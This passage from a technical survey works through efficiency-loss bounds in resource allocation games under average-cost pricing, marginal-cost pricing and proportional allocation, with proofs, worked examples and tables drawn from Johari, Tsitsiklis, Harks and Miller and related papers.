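The loss grows with the number of users because each user's payoff is $x_i^2$. A user's gain on each unit equals the amount it takes, so this gain shrinks as users become smaller and behave more like price-takers. When $n$ users of similar size share a total of roughly $a_1$, each takes about $a_1/n$ and has a payoff of about $a_1^2/n^2$, for a combined surplus of about $a_1^2/n$. The optimal surplus is $a_1^2/4$ for any number of users, so the ratio of equilibrium surplus to optimal surplus is roughly $4/n$. Gordon's fishermen, who enter until the rent is gone, are the limiting case.

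The users in the worst game also become more alike as their number grows. The ratio of the top user's slope to that of each other user is $n+3$ to $n+2$, so with ten users, the other nine value a unit only 8% less than the top user does. For this reason, the guarantee for arbitrary users is never far below the guarantee for identical users. It is at most a ninth lower, and the gap is widest at three users.

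We can also split the loss in the worst game into the part due to the wrong total and the part due to the wrong division. With $a_1 = 1$ and a cost of $X^2$, these are

$$\frac{(n-1)^2}{4(n+3)^2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{n-1}{(n+3)^2}.$$

In the worst case, dividing the resource wrongly between two users causes four times as much loss as overusing it. The two losses are equal with five users. With a hundred, the wrong division accounts for only about 4% of the loss and overuse for the rest.

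The number of users matters less if one of them is large. If $s_i = x_i/X$ is user $i$'s share of total use and $s_1$ is the largest share, the fraction from the derivation becomes

$$\text{ratio} \ge \frac{4\sum_i s_i^2}{(1 + s_1)^2}.$$

If one user takes half of the total, the ratio is at least $4/9$, even if thousands of others share the rest. A supplier who can see the equilibrium shares and knows that the average cost is convex can compute this guarantee without knowing anyone's valuation. The guarantee disappears only when every share becomes small.

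No guarantee covers all population sizes. In *The Impact of Marginal Cost Pricing in Resource Allocation Games*, Harks and Miller (2008) note that the price of anarchy is unbounded even for a single resource whose cost per unit is a straight line, and present tolls as a response.

### When the average cost levels off

The weaker guarantee of $1/n$ applies when $C$ is convex but the average cost may not be. It has a short proof. At equilibrium the top user's slope satisfies $a_1 \le C'(X)$, since under average-cost pricing no user faces more than the marginal cost. The optimal surplus is the maximum of $a_1 Y - C(Y)$ over $Y$, so it can only rise if we replace $a_1$ with $C'(X)$. Because $C$ is convex, the maximum is then at $Y = X$, where it equals

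$$X\,C'(X) - C(X) = X^2 c'.$$

The equilibrium surplus is still $c'\sum_i x_i^2$. The ratio is therefore at least $\sum_i s_i^2$, the sum of squared shares that economists use to measure market concentration. This sum has its smallest value, $1/n$, when all $n$ shares are equal.

An example comes arbitrarily close to this bound. Suppose two colleagues share a data plan in which the first unit is free and each further unit costs \$1, and they split the bill in proportion to use. Each values every unit at 99 cents. Their combined surplus is largest at one unit, where it is 99 cents. But the average cost of $X$ units is $1 - 1/X$ dollars, which stays below 99 cents until they reach 100 units. At equilibrium they take 25 units each and pay 98 cents per unit, so each gains one cent per unit. Their combined surplus is 50 cents, about half of the optimum.

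The colleagues have bought 49 units at \$1 that are worth 99 cents each. Every one of these purchases wastes just a cent, but the average cost rises so slowly that neither has much reason to stop. With ten colleagues the total is 90 units and the surplus is 10 cents. As the value of a unit gets closer to \$1, the ratio for $n$ users approaches $1/n$. (The sharp corner in the cost at one unit doesn't matter, since rounding it off slightly changes almost nothing.)

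So a supplier who wants to rely on the $4/(n+3)$ bound has to check the shape of the average cost as well as whether the marginal cost is rising. With ten users, the bound guarantees about 31% of the surplus, but if the average cost has the wrong shape, only about 10% may be kept.

### Networks

In a network, each user can divide its traffic among several routes, and each route may use several links. Harks and Miller prove that the bounds for a single resource hold for any network, so losses on different links don't compound.

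The proof compares the equilibrium and the optimum link by link. With linear valuations, one more unit at equilibrium is worth at most as much to a user as it would cost that user to send it along any available route. This cost is the sum of $c_r + x_{ir}\,c_r'$ over the links $r$ on the route, where $x_{ir}$ is the user's traffic on link $r$, and $c_r$ and $c_r'$ are the link's average cost and its slope. Multiplying each of these inequalities by the amount the user would send along that route at the optimum, adding them up, and subtracting the optimal cost gives an upper limit on the optimal surplus, with a separate term for each link.

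If the average costs are convex, the algebra for a single resource shows that each link's term is at most

$$\frac{n+3}{4}\;c_r' \sum_i x_{ir}^2.$$

On the routes that users choose, the inequalities hold with equality, so the equilibrium surplus is the sum of $c_r'\sum_i x_{ir}^2$ over all links. The ratio for the whole network is therefore at least $4/(n+3)$. This bound doesn't depend on the network's layout, so a supplier can use it without knowing which routes are available to whom.

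### Gordon's fishery with a fixed number of boats

The bounds assume that users choose how much of the resource to take. Gordon's fishermen choose how much effort to put in, and Moulin and Watts's result that this makes overuse worse has a large effect here. Take the fishery from above, where the first unit of effort brings in four times its cost, but fix the number of identical fishermen. Its average cost per unit of catch is convex, so the guarantee for identical users applies if they choose catches:

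| Fishermen | Guarantee for identical users | Ratio if they choose catches | Ratio if they choose effort |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.889 | 0.942 | 0.804 |
| 10 | 0.331 | 0.512 | 0.213 |
| 100 | 0.039 | 0.083 | 0.022 |

When the fishermen choose catches, the fishery does better than the worst case, though its surplus still shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$. When they choose effort, all three ratios fall below the guarantee. A fisherman who commits to a catch has to work longer if others take more fish, so each fish costs him more. One who commits to a number of days at sea catches less when others fish more, so part of the cost of his own extra days falls on the others as a smaller catch. The stock and the boats are the same in both cases, but a regulator who applied the average-cost bounds to a fleet that chooses its days at sea would overestimate how much surplus survives.

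## How large is the loss when users pay the marginal cost?

Under marginal-cost pricing, users take too little in total because each of them holds back to keep the price down. When the cost is $X^2$ and the users are identical, the loss is a quarter of the maximum surplus with one user and less than 1% with ten. The loss can be much larger when users have different valuations, depending on the shape of the marginal cost curve. If the curve is a straight line, users always achieve at least two thirds of the maximum surplus, however many of them there are. If it is any smooth convex curve, the guaranteed fraction falls roughly as $2/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of users. If it has a corner, no fraction is guaranteed, even with two users.

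The price is now $p(X) = C'(X)$, and we assume that it is convex.

### One user

A single user who faces a convex price loses at most a third of the surplus. Johari proves this by comparing areas. As before, a straight-line valuation is the worst case, so let each unit be worth $a$ to the user. If the user takes $x$ units at a price $p$ below $a$, its payoff is $(a-p)x$. The surplus is at least this much because the supplier doesn't lose money.

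The missing surplus comes from the units beyond $x$ that are worth more than they cost to supply. One more unit would cost the user $p + x\,p'$, where $p'$ is the slope of the price just above $x$. Since the user stops at $x$, this cost is at least $a$, so the slope is at least $(a-p)/x$. A convex price keeps rising at this rate or faster, so it reaches $a$ by the time the total is $2x$. The missing surplus is the area between $a$ and the price curve, which fits inside a triangle with base $x$ and height $a-p$, so it is at most $(a-p)x/2$. This is half of what the user already gets, so the ratio is at least $2/3$.

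Johari and Tsitsiklis give a price that attains the bound. The price per unit is zero up to a total of 1 and $p(X) = X - 1$ above that. A single user values every unit at 1. The user takes exactly one unit, because a larger amount $x$ would cost $x(x-1)$ and leave a payoff of $2x - x^2$, which is less than 1. The surplus is therefore 1. At the optimum the user takes two units, and the surplus is $3/2$ because the second unit costs only $1/2$ to supply. The user doesn't take the second unit because the higher price would also apply to the first.

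### Straight-line marginal cost

Johari and Tsitsiklis (2006) prove that the same guarantee of $2/3$ holds for any number of users with any concave valuations, as long as the marginal cost is a straight line. They argue that this is useful in practice because a network operator can often approximate its costs by such a line but is unlikely to know its users' valuations in detail.

Their proof solves for the worst game directly, by treating the users' amounts and slopes as unknowns and minimising the surplus subject to the equilibrium conditions. We can get the same answer more quickly from the users' shares. Let $C'(X) = X$. (A steeper line only changes the units of measurement, and a constant added to the marginal cost has the same effect as lowering every user's value per unit by that constant.) With linear valuations, each user with a positive amount stops at $a_i = X + x_i$. The equilibrium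 surplus is then

$$\sum_i a_i x_i - \frac{X^2}{2} = \frac{X^2}{2} + \sum_i x_i^2.$$

The optimum gives everything to the top user, user 1, until the marginal cost reaches $a_1$. This yields $a_1^2/2$, which equals $(X + x_1)^2/2$. In terms of the shares $s_i = x_i/X$,

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{1 + 2\sum_i s_i^2}{(1+s_1)^2} \;\ge\; \frac{1 + 2s_1^2}{(1+s_1)^2} = \frac23 + \frac{(1-2s_1)^2}{3(1+s_1)^2}.$$

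The last term can't be negative, so the ratio is at least $2/3$. The ratio gets arbitrarily close to this bound only when the top user has half of the total and every other user is very small.

The worst case therefore has one user who values a unit at 1 and a large crowd whose members value it at $2/3$. Each member of the crowd is so small that it behaves like a price-taker, and the crowd keeps taking more until the price reaches $2/3$. At this price the top user stops at $x_1 = 1/3$, since $1 = 2/3 + 1/3$. The price equals the total, so the total is $2/3$ and the crowd takes the other $1/3$. The surplus is

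$$\frac13\cdot 1 + \frac13\cdot\frac23 - \frac12\left(\frac23\right)^2 = \frac13,$$

while the optimum is $1 - 1/2 = 1/2$.

It helps to see what happens without the crowd. The top user alone takes $1/2$, which is half of the efficient amount, and the surplus is $3/8$. But its restraint keeps the price at $1/2$, and at this price the resource is a bargain for anyone who values a unit at $2/3$. So the crowd moves into the space that the top user has left. Two things follow:

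- The total rises from $1/2$ to $2/3$. The additional units are worth more than they cost, but not by much, and they add only $1/72$ to the surplus.
- The top user responds to the higher price by cutting its own demand from $1/2$ to $1/3$. The crowd takes over this $1/6$, and each unit is worth $1/3$ less to the crowd than to the top user, for a loss of $1/18$.

The crowd lowers the surplus by $1/24$, even though it brings the total closer to the optimum. A crowd with lower valuations would reduce the surplus less because it would take less, and with valuations of $1/2$ or below it would take nothing. A crowd with higher valuations would take more, but each unit it took would reduce the surplus by less. If the crowd values a unit at $b$, between $1/2$ and 1, the surplus is $1 - 2b + \tfrac32 b^2$, which is lowest at $b = 2/3$.

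With exactly $n$ users, minimising the ratio over all possible shares gives $2(n+2)/(3n+5)$. For the same costs, the worst ratio under average-cost pricing is $4/(n+3)$:

| Users | Worst ratio, average cost | Worst ratio, marginal cost |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.727 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.714 |
| 10 | 0.308 | 0.686 |
| 100 | 0.039 | 0.669 |

Average-cost pricing gives a supplier the better guarantee when there are only one or two users. With three or more, marginal-cost pricing gives the better guarantee, and the gap between the two widens quickly as the number of users grows.

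Johari and Tsitsiklis extend the guarantee of $2/3$ to networks in which each user chooses how much to send along each path. A user needs to know only the total price of a path, not the price of every link on it. The proof shows that any equilibrium of this game is also an equilibrium of a game in which users request capacity from every link separately. With linear valuations, this second game breaks up into an independent game for each link, and the result for a single link applies to each one. (A modified price can raise the guarantee slightly for these costs.)

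### Costs of higher degree

Congestion often grows faster than a straight line allows. Harks and Miller point out that road engineers usually model delay with polynomials fitted to traffic data. For polynomial costs with non-negative coefficients and degree at most $d$, they calculate the exact worst ratio over any number of users:

$$\frac{1 + d\,s^2}{\big(1 + (d-1)s\big)^{d/(d-1)}}, \qquad s = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d-1}+1}.$$

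The worst game again has a top user who values a unit at 1 and a crowd who value it less, and $s$ is the top user's share of the total. To see where the formula comes from, take $C(X) = X^d/d$, so that the price is $X^{d-1}$. The crowd takes more until the price equals its value per unit. The top user stops when

$$1 = X^{d-1}\big(1 + (d-1)s\big).$$

The equilibrium surplus is $(1 - 1/d)\,X^d(1 + d\,s^2)$, and the optimal surplus is $1 - 1/d$. Dividing the first by the second and eliminating $X$ gives the formula for the ratio at any share $s$, and the ratio is smallest at the share given above. The worst-case loss is no larger when a cost mixes several powers. Harks and Miller replace such a resource with a chain of resources, each with a single power in its cost, which every user must buy together, and their bound also holds for chains.

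| Degree $d$ | Top user's share | Crowd's value per unit | Total (optimum 1) | Worst ratio |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.414 | 0.547 | 0.740 | 0.613 |
| 4 | 0.366 | 0.477 | 0.781 | 0.572 |
| 5 | 0.333 | 0.429 | 0.809 | 0.539 |
| 10 | 0.250 | 0.308 | 0.877 | 0.439 |
| 100 | 0.091 | 0.100 | 0.977 | 0.178 |

Degree 2 is the straight-line case, where the worst ratio is $2/3$. As the degree rises, the total gets closer to the optimum but the worst ratio falls, so more of the loss comes from dividing the resource wrongly. At degree 10, wrong division accounts for about 90% of the loss. In every row, the worst ratio is exactly twice the amount that the top user takes. At the optimum, that amount would be 1.

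A steep price does this because it gives the top user more reason to hold back. When a user has a share $s$ of the total, taking another unit raises the price, which adds $(d-1)s$ times the price to the user's bill, on top of the unit's own price. At degree 10, a user with a quarter of the total stops when another unit is still worth more than three times its price. Most of the resource then goes to users who value it less than a third as much.

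### Any smooth convex marginal cost

For large $d$ the worst ratio is close to $2/\sqrt d$. Since the degree can be as high as we like, no guarantee can cover all smooth convex marginal costs and all numbers of users at once. There is one for each fixed number of users, though. Harks and Miller prove that if the marginal cost is convex and differentiable, the worst ratio for $n$ users satisfies

$$\frac{4}{3 + \sqrt{5+4n}} \;\le\; \text{worst ratio} \;\le\; \frac{2}{\sqrt n + 1}.$$

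(The paper gives the upper limit in a longer but equivalent form.) For ten users the two limits are 0.412 and 0.481, and for a hundred they are 0.173 and 0.182. The price of anarchy therefore grows like $\sqrt n/2$, compared with growth proportional to $n$ under average-cost pricing.

The upper limit comes from the same family of games as the polynomial bound, but with $n-1$ equal users in place of the crowd and a degree that tends to infinity. As the degree grows, the cost acts more like a fixed capacity of 1, because carrying less than 1 costs almost nothing and carrying more is prohibitively expensive.

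In an example with a hundred users, the top user values a unit at 1 and takes a tenth of the capacity. The other 99 value a unit at $1/11$ and share the remaining nine tenths equally, so each has $1/110$. The surplus is $0.1 + 0.9/11 = 2/11$, whereas giving the top user the whole capacity would yield 1. The top user doesn't take more, even though the price is almost zero, because the price has a slope of about 10 at this point. One more unit would cost it $0.1 \times 10 = 1$ through the higher price on what it already has, which is what the unit is worth to it. The same calculation for any other user gives $10/110 = 1/11$, so no user wants to change its share.

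We can also see from this example why the square root appears. At very high degree, every user's value per unit is proportional to its share, and the ratio approaches

$$\frac{\sum_i s_i^2}{s_1} \;\approx\; s_1 + \frac{1}{n\,s_1}.$$

On the right, $s_1$ is the top user's contribution to the surplus and $1/(n s_1)$ is roughly everyone else's. A larger top share increases the top user's contribution, but it also means the others value the resource less relative to the top user. The sum is smallest when the two contributions are equal, at $s_1 = 1/\sqrt n$, where it is about $2/\sqrt n$.

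### How the proof avoids finding the worst game

Solving for the worst game, as Johari and Tsitsiklis do, gets harder as the cost function gets more complicated. Harks and Miller replace this step with a variational inequality, a condition which states that no user gains by starting to move from the equilibrium towards some other allocation. For one resource and linear valuations it reads

$$\big(a_i - p - x_i\,p'\big)(y_i - x_i) \le 0,$$

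where $x_i$ is the user's equilibrium amount, $y_i$ is any other amount, and $p$ and $p'$ are the price and its slope at the equilibrium total.

Let $y_i$ be the optimal amounts and $Y$ their total. The first bracket is zero for every user with a positive equilibrium amount and at most zero for the rest, so $a_i y_i \le (p + x_i\,p')\,y_i$. Adding this up over the users and subtracting the cost of $Y$ limits the optimal surplus $S^*$:

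$$S^* \le pY - C(Y) + p'\sum_i x_i y_i.$$

The valuations no longer appear in this expression. The equilibrium surplus has a similar form, $S = pX - C(X) + p'\sum_i x_i^2$, and we still have to compare the two for all possible amounts.

Suppose first that $Y$ is larger than $X$. A convex price lies on or above its tangent at $X$, so supplying $Y$ costs at least $C(X) + p(Y-X) + \tfrac12 p'(Y-X)^2$. No user takes more than $x_1$ at the equilibrium, so $\sum_i x_i y_i$ is at most $x_1 Y$. Putting these together,

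$$S^* \le pX - C(X) + p'\left[x_1 Y - \tfrac12 (Y-X)^2\right] \le pX - C(X) + p'\left[x_1 X + \tfrac12 x_1^2\right],$$

because the bracket is largest at $Y = X + x_1$. If $Y$ is $X$ or less, the limit on $S^*$ is no higher. The supplier's profit, $pX - C(X)$, appears in both $S$ and the limit on $S^*$. It isn't negative, so dropping it from both can only lower the ratio. What is left depends only on the shares:

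$$\text{ratio} \;\ge\; \frac{2\sum_i s_i^2}{s_1(2+s_1)}.$$

The ratio is $2/3$ with one user, as in the triangle argument, and $2n/(2n+1)$ with $n$ identical users. Its smallest value over all choices of $n$ shares is $4/(3+\sqrt{5+4n})$, which is the lower bound in Harks and Miller's result.

Harks and Miller turn this into a general method by looking for a number $\lambda$ such that the optimal surplus is at most $\lambda$ times the equilibrium surplus for all possible amounts. The equilibrium then achieves at least $1/\lambda$ of the optimal surplus. The same method, with a different expression for the user's bill, gave the network bounds for average-cost pricing, and it covers networks here too. An earlier version of the argument, in Harks and Miller's *Efficiency and stability of Nash equilibria in resource allocation games* (2009), guaranteed only $2/(2n+1)$ of the optimal surplus with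 $n$ users, which is less than 10% for ten users.

The lower limit is the exact worst ratio for every $n$. The ratio approaches this limit when the price stays near zero until just before the equilibrium total $X$ and then rises in a straight line, with the corner rounded so that the price already has its final slope at $X$. The supplier's profit is then close to zero, the price follows its tangent beyond $X$, and every inequality in the proof comes arbitrarily close to an equality. For two users, the worst ratio is 0.606, with the top user taking about 77% of the total.

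### A price with a corner

The rounding in this last example matters. In an earlier example, two users lost more than 99% of the surplus under a price that was flat up to a total of 1 and steep afterwards. The flat stretch does not cause the loss, since in Johari's version the price rises everywhere. That price is $aX$ up to a total of 1 and $a + b(X-1)$ beyond it, where $a$ is small and $b$ is large.

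Let $a = 0.01$ and $b = 100$. User 1 values a unit at 1 and user 2 values it at about 0.0199. At the optimum, user 1 takes slightly more than one unit, user 2 takes nothing, and the surplus is almost exactly 1. But the following is an equilibrium:

| | User 1 | User 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Amount | 0.0099 | 0.9901 |
| Value of a unit | 1 | 0.0199 |
| Cost to the user of one more unit | 1 | 99.02 |
| Saving to the user from one unit less | 0.0101 | 0.0199 |

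(The last two rows are rates for very small changes.) Neither user gains by moving, for much the same reasons as in the earlier example. The surplus is 0.0246, about 2.5% of the optimum. With $a = 0.001$ and $b = 1000$ the ratio is 0.25%, and it goes to zero as $a$ goes to zero and $b$ goes to infinity, even with only two users.

If the price is differentiable, this can't happen. All users then face the same slope whether they are considering a little more or a little less, and every user with a positive amount satisfies

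$$a_i - p = p'\,x_i.$$

As long as the price is rising, a user who values the resource less also takes less of it, so the user who values it most must have at least $1/n$ of the total. The guarantee for $n$ users relies on this. At a corner, user 1's decision depends on the slope $b$ and user 2's on the slope $a$, so the user with the low valuation can hold nearly all of the resource.

The corner also allows many equilibria with the same total. In the example, user 1 could have any amount from 0.0099 to nearly 1. Rounding off the corner over any stretch, however short, leaves only one equilibrium, in line with Johari's uniqueness result. User 1 then takes about 0.99, user 2 takes about 0.01, and the ratio jumps to 0.985.

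Harks and Miller note that many cost functions in applications are smooth, including polynomial road delays and the standard formula for delay in a queue. The corner therefore seems to matter little in practice, but I would be cautious about assuming this where a smooth price bends very sharply.

A slight rounding changes every payoff only slightly, so at the bad division each user could gain only a tiny amount by moving alone. Users who ignore such small gains might stay there.

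### Firms that choose how much to produce

These results also apply to Cournot oligopoly, a model from 1838 in which a few firms choose how much to produce and the market price falls as their total output rises. Johari and Tsitsiklis show that each such game with convex production costs and a concave demand curve corresponds exactly to a game between users who pay the marginal cost.

Suppose firm $i$ produces $x_i$ at a cost of $K_i(x_i)$, and the market price is $P(X)$. Choose a constant $G$ at least as large as the highest price and the highest marginal cost that can matter. Then define a user's valuation and a resource price by

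$$U_i(x_i) = G x_i - K_i(x_i), \qquad p(X) = G - P(X).$$

The user's payoff is $U_i(x_i) - x_i\,p(X) = x_i\,P(X) - K_i(x_i)$, which is the firm's profit. The two games also have the same total surplus, equilibria and optimum. A firm with low costs corresponds to a user with a high valuation.

The worst case for a straight-line marginal cost becomes a market with price $1 - X$, one firm that produces for free, and many small firms with a cost of $1/3$ per unit. The equilibrium price is $1/3$, the efficient firm sells $1/3$, and the small firms sell $1/3$ in total. The surplus is $1/3$ instead of the maximum $1/2$. Without the small firms, the efficient firm would be a monopolist and the surplus would be $3/8$, so competition from inefficient firms reduces the surplus in this market. *Efficiency Loss in a Cournot Oligopoly with Convex Market Demand* (Tsitsiklis and Xu, 2012) also gives an example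 in which a monopoly yields more surplus than a Cournot equilibrium.

The bound for smooth convex marginal costs first appeared in this setting. Guo and Yang proved in *The Price of Anarchy of Cournot Oligopoly* (2005) that the price of anarchy for $n$ firms and a concave demand curve is at most $(3+\sqrt{4n+5})/4$. Harks and Miller extended this result from one resource to networks. Guo and Yang state their bounds in terms of market shares, which an outsider can observe, while firms' costs are usually private. For four firms with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the formula from the proof above guarantees 62.5% of the optimal surplus under any smooth concave demand curve. If demand is a straight line, the guarantee is about 82%.

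Economists often use convex demand curves instead, where the price falls steeply at first and then levels off. The triangle argument fails for these because the price falls more slowly beyond the equilibrium, so the missing surplus can be larger than the triangle. Tsitsiklis and Xu give a bound that depends on how much the curve bends, measured by the ratio of its slope at the equilibrium to its average slope between the equilibrium and the optimum. The bound is $2/3$ when this ratio is 1, as it is for a straight line, and falls to zero as the ratio grows.

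Harks and Miller study a single shared resource whose marginal cost rises ever more slowly. They show that the surplus is at least half of its maximum for any number of users, provided that the marginal cost is differentiable and the users' combined bill, $X\,p(X)$, is convex. The convexity condition limits how quickly the price can level off.

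## How large is the loss when supply is fixed and users bid for shares?

Under the pricing rules described so far, each user requests an amount and the supplier then sets the price. This fails when supply is fixed, because the requests may exceed the supply. Under the proportional allocation mechanism, users name payments instead, and any set of payments leads to a feasible division. Users then keep at least three quarters of the maximum surplus, for any number of users and any concave valuations. The guarantee drops to about 66% if the supplier can provide more at a rising cost. In a network, the guarantee still holds if users bid on every link separately, but not if each user makes a single bid for a whole path.

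### How the mechanism works

As before, let the capacity be 1 and let $W$ be the sum of all payments. User $i$ pays $w_i$ and receives $x_i = w_i/W$, so the price per unit is $p = W$. If two users pay 3 and 1, the price is 4 and they get $3/4$ and $1/4$. If the first user raises its payment to 5, the price becomes 6 and the second user, who still pays 1, gets only $1/6$. Choosing a payment $w_i$ therefore amounts to promising to buy $w_i/p$ at whatever price $p$ results. Johari notes that economists have studied the same rule as a raffle for raising money for charity, and computer scientists as a way of sharing processor time. The rule is appealing in a network because each user sends only one number instead of a whole demand curve.

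Supply costs nothing up to the capacity, so the surplus is the sum of the valuations. Kelly showed in 1997 that price-taking users reach the optimum, and the proof is short. Let $p$ be the marginal value of the resource at the optimum to the users who receive some of it. At a price of $p$, each price-taking user maximizes its payoff by buying the amount $x_i$ it receives at the optimum. These amounts add up to 1, so the payments $p\,x_i$ add up to $p$, and the supplier therefore sets the price at $p$.

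For price-anticipating users, the earlier condition for linear valuations extends to any concave valuation, with the slope $U_i'(x_i)$ in place of $a_i$:

$$U_i'(x_i)\,(1 - x_i) = p.$$

A user with a tenth of the capacity stops raising its bid when another unit is worth 11% more to it than the price, and a user with half the capacity stops when another unit is worth twice the price. For a user who pays nothing, $U_i'(0)$ is at most $p$.

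### Why there is exactly one equilibrium

The condition above is the one a price-taking user would follow if the slope of its valuation were $U_i'(x)(1-x)$ and not $U_i'(x)$. The valuation with this slope is

$$\hat U_i(x) = (1 - x)\,U_i(x) + \int_0^x U_i(z)\,dz.$$

Price-taking users maximise the sum of their valuations. Price-anticipating users therefore maximise the sum of these altered valuations, without intending to. The slope of each altered valuation falls strictly as $x$ grows, even if the true valuation is linear, so the sum has only one maximum and the game has only one equilibrium. Johari credits this argument to Hajek and Gopalakrishnan.

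An equilibrium requires at least two users. A single user gets the whole capacity for any positive payment and nothing if it pays nothing. It can always do better by reducing a positive payment slightly, so it has no optimal payment.

The altered valuations also yield a quick guarantee. The integral is $x$ times the average of $U_i$ between 0 and $x$. Because $U_i$ is increasing, this average is at most $U_i(x)$, and because $U_i$ is concave with $U_i(0) \ge 0$, it is at least half of $U_i(x)$. So $\hat U_i(x)$ always lies between $\tfrac12 U_i(x)$ and $U_i(x)$. Writing $x_i$ for the equilibrium amounts and $x_i^*$ for the optimal ones,

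$$\sum_i U_i(x_i) \;\ge\; \sum_i \hat U_i(x_i) \;\ge\; \sum_i \hat U_i(x_i^*) \;\ge\; \frac12 \sum_i U_i(x_i^*).$$

The middle step holds because the equilibrium maximises the altered sum. So users never lose more than half of the surplus, and the true worst-case loss is smaller.

### The bound of three quarters

*Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game* gives the exact bound. As with the other rules, linear valuations are the worst case, so let user $i$ value each unit at $a_i$. Number the users so that user 1 has the highest value, and choose the unit of money so that $a_1 = 1$. The optimum gives user 1 everything and has a surplus of 1.

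Let $x$ be user 1's share at the equilibrium. Its own condition fixes the price at $p = 1 - x$. Every other user with a positive share has $a_i = p/(1 - x_i)$, which is at least $p$. The others hold $1 - x$ between them, so

$$\text{ratio} \;\ge\; x + (1 - x)(1 - x) = 1 - x + x^2 = \frac34 + \left(x - \frac12\right)^2.$$

The ratio is therefore at least $3/4$, and it comes close to $3/4$ only if the top user has about half the capacity and every other user has a very small share.

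In the worst case, one user values a unit at 1 and a large crowd values it at $1/2$. The crowd's members behave like price-takers and bid the price up to $1/2$. At that price, the top user takes half the capacity and the crowd gets the other half, so the surplus is $1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4$. The top user pays $1/4$ for a share it values at $1/2$. It could get the rest by paying much more, but that would raise the price of the half it already has.

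If the crowd values each unit at $b$, the price is $b$ and the crowd takes $b$ units. Each of these units would be worth $1 - b$ more to the top user, so the loss is $b(1 - b)$. Raising $b$ increases the amount the crowd takes but reduces the loss per unit, and the total loss is largest at $b = 1/2$.

With exactly $n$ users, Johari shows that the worst game has $n - 1$ equal users in place of the crowd. Minimising over the top user's share, each of them values a unit at

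$$b = \frac{1}{1 + \sqrt{n/(n-1)}}, \qquad \text{and the worst ratio is } 1 - b^2.$$

| Users | Top user's share | Others' value per unit | Worst ratio |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.707 | 0.414 | 0.828 |
| 3 | 0.633 | 0.449 | 0.798 |
| 10 | 0.538 | 0.487 | 0.763 |
| 100 | 0.504 | 0.499 | 0.751 |

Most of the worst-case loss can already occur with a few users. Under average-cost pricing, the guarantee for a hundred users is 4% even in the favourable case, and under marginal-cost pricing it is 17% for general smooth convex prices. Under those rules, users can choose the wrong total, or a steep price can discourage the top user without limit. When supply is fixed, the total is always right, and a user with share $x_i$ keeps raising its bid as long as another unit is worth more than $1/(1 - x_i)$ times the price.

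The proof assumes that users know enough about one another to reach the equilibrium. *On the Efficiency of the Proportional Allocation Mechanism for Divisible Resources* calls this assumption of complete information essential. Fixed budgets and uncertainty about other users each need a separate treatment. When the capacity is random and nobody knows it in advance, Johari lets users bid for fractions of it. The guarantee of $3/4$ then holds for expected surplus, because a user's expected valuation of a fraction is still concave.

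### Two users, and who gets the money

The first row of the table is Johari's two-user example from earlier. If the users value a unit at 1 and $a$, with $a$ below 1, they divide the capacity in proportion to these values, and the surplus is

$$\frac{1 + a^2}{1 + a},$$

which has its minimum of $2\sqrt2 - 2$ at $a = \sqrt2 - 1$. At this point the payments look very different from those of price-taking users:

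| | Price-taking | Price-anticipating |
|---|---:|---:|
| Price per unit | 1 | 0.293 |
| First user's share | 1 | 0.707 |
| First user's payoff | 0 | 0.500 |
| Second user's payoff | 0 | 0.036 |
| Supplier's revenue | 1 | 0.293 |
| Surplus | 1 | 0.828 |

The supplier loses 0.707 when the users begin to anticipate the price. The users gain 0.536 of this, and the remaining 0.172 disappears. Johari proves that the supplier's revenue always falls in this way, whatever the valuations, and no fraction of it is safe. With values of 1 and 0.01, the revenue drops from 1 to about 0.01, although the surplus stays at 99% of the optimum. A supplier who cares about income would thus find little comfort in the bound of $3/4$. (There is a weaker guarantee for linear valuations: the revenue is at least half of the second-highest value, which is what the supplier would earn in an auction where the highest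 bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.)

Such a supplier can sometimes raise its revenue by hiding part of the capacity when valuations are curved. Johari shows that this doesn't work with linear valuations, because revenue is then proportional to the capacity on offer. For a curved example, suppose two users each value the next unit at $1 - x$ when they have $x$, and the true capacity is 1.5. If the supplier offers all of it, each user gets 0.75, the price is 0.125 and the revenue is 0.19. If the supplier offers only 1, the price and the revenue both rise to 0.25, but the surplus falls from 0.94 to 0.75. The bound of $3/4$ doesn't account for surplus lost by holding capacity back, because it compares the equilibrium only with the best use of the capacity on offer.

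### When supply can grow at a cost

Many links have no hard limit, and carrying more traffic just causes more delay. In a 2005 sequel, also called *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, Johari, Mannor and Tsitsiklis apply the mechanism to a link with a cost function $C(X)$. Users still name payments, but the supplier now picks the total $X$ so that the payments add up to $W = X\,p(X)$, where $p = C'$ is the marginal cost. User $i$ receives $w_i/p(X)$. Price-taking users again reach the optimum.

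The price is the same as under marginal-cost pricing, and the only difference is that users name payments and not amounts. This turns out to matter a great deal. Let $s_i$ be user $i$'s share of the total, and let $e = X\,p'(X)/p(X)$, which is the percentage by which the price rises when the total rises by 1%. A user who names an amount stops when

$$U_i'(x_i) = p\,(1 + s_i e),$$

while a user who names a payment stops when

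$$U_i'(x_i)\left(1 - \frac{s_i e}{1 + e}\right) = p.$$

Suppose a user has half of the total and the cost has degree 10, so that $e = 9$. If users name amounts, this user stops asking for more when another unit is worth 5.5 times the price, compared with 1.8 times if they name payments. When a user cuts the amount it demands, the others' amounts stay the same, so the total and the price both fall. When it cuts its payment instead, the others' payments stay the same and buy more as the price starts to fall. This offsets most of the user's reduction, so the price falls only a little and the user gains less by holding back.

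For the cost $C(X) = X^d/d$, the method used above for fixed supply gives the worst ratio over any number of users:

| Degree $d$ | Users name amounts | Users name payments |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.741 |
| 3 | 0.613 | 0.744 |
| 10 | 0.439 | 0.748 |

A cost function of very high degree acts like a fixed capacity, so the loss should approach 25% as the degree rises, and Johari, Mannor and Tsitsiklis show that it does.

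Users also avoid the large loss at a corner in the price when they name payments instead of amounts. In the earlier example, where the price was $0.01X$ up to a total of 1 and had a slope of 100 beyond it, users who named amounts could end up with 2.5% of the surplus. Users who name payments keep about 98% with the same price and valuations.

Corners still produce the worst case, but it is a mild one. Johari, Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that for any convex marginal cost that starts at zero, the ratio is at least

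$$4\sqrt2 - 5 \approx 0.657.$$

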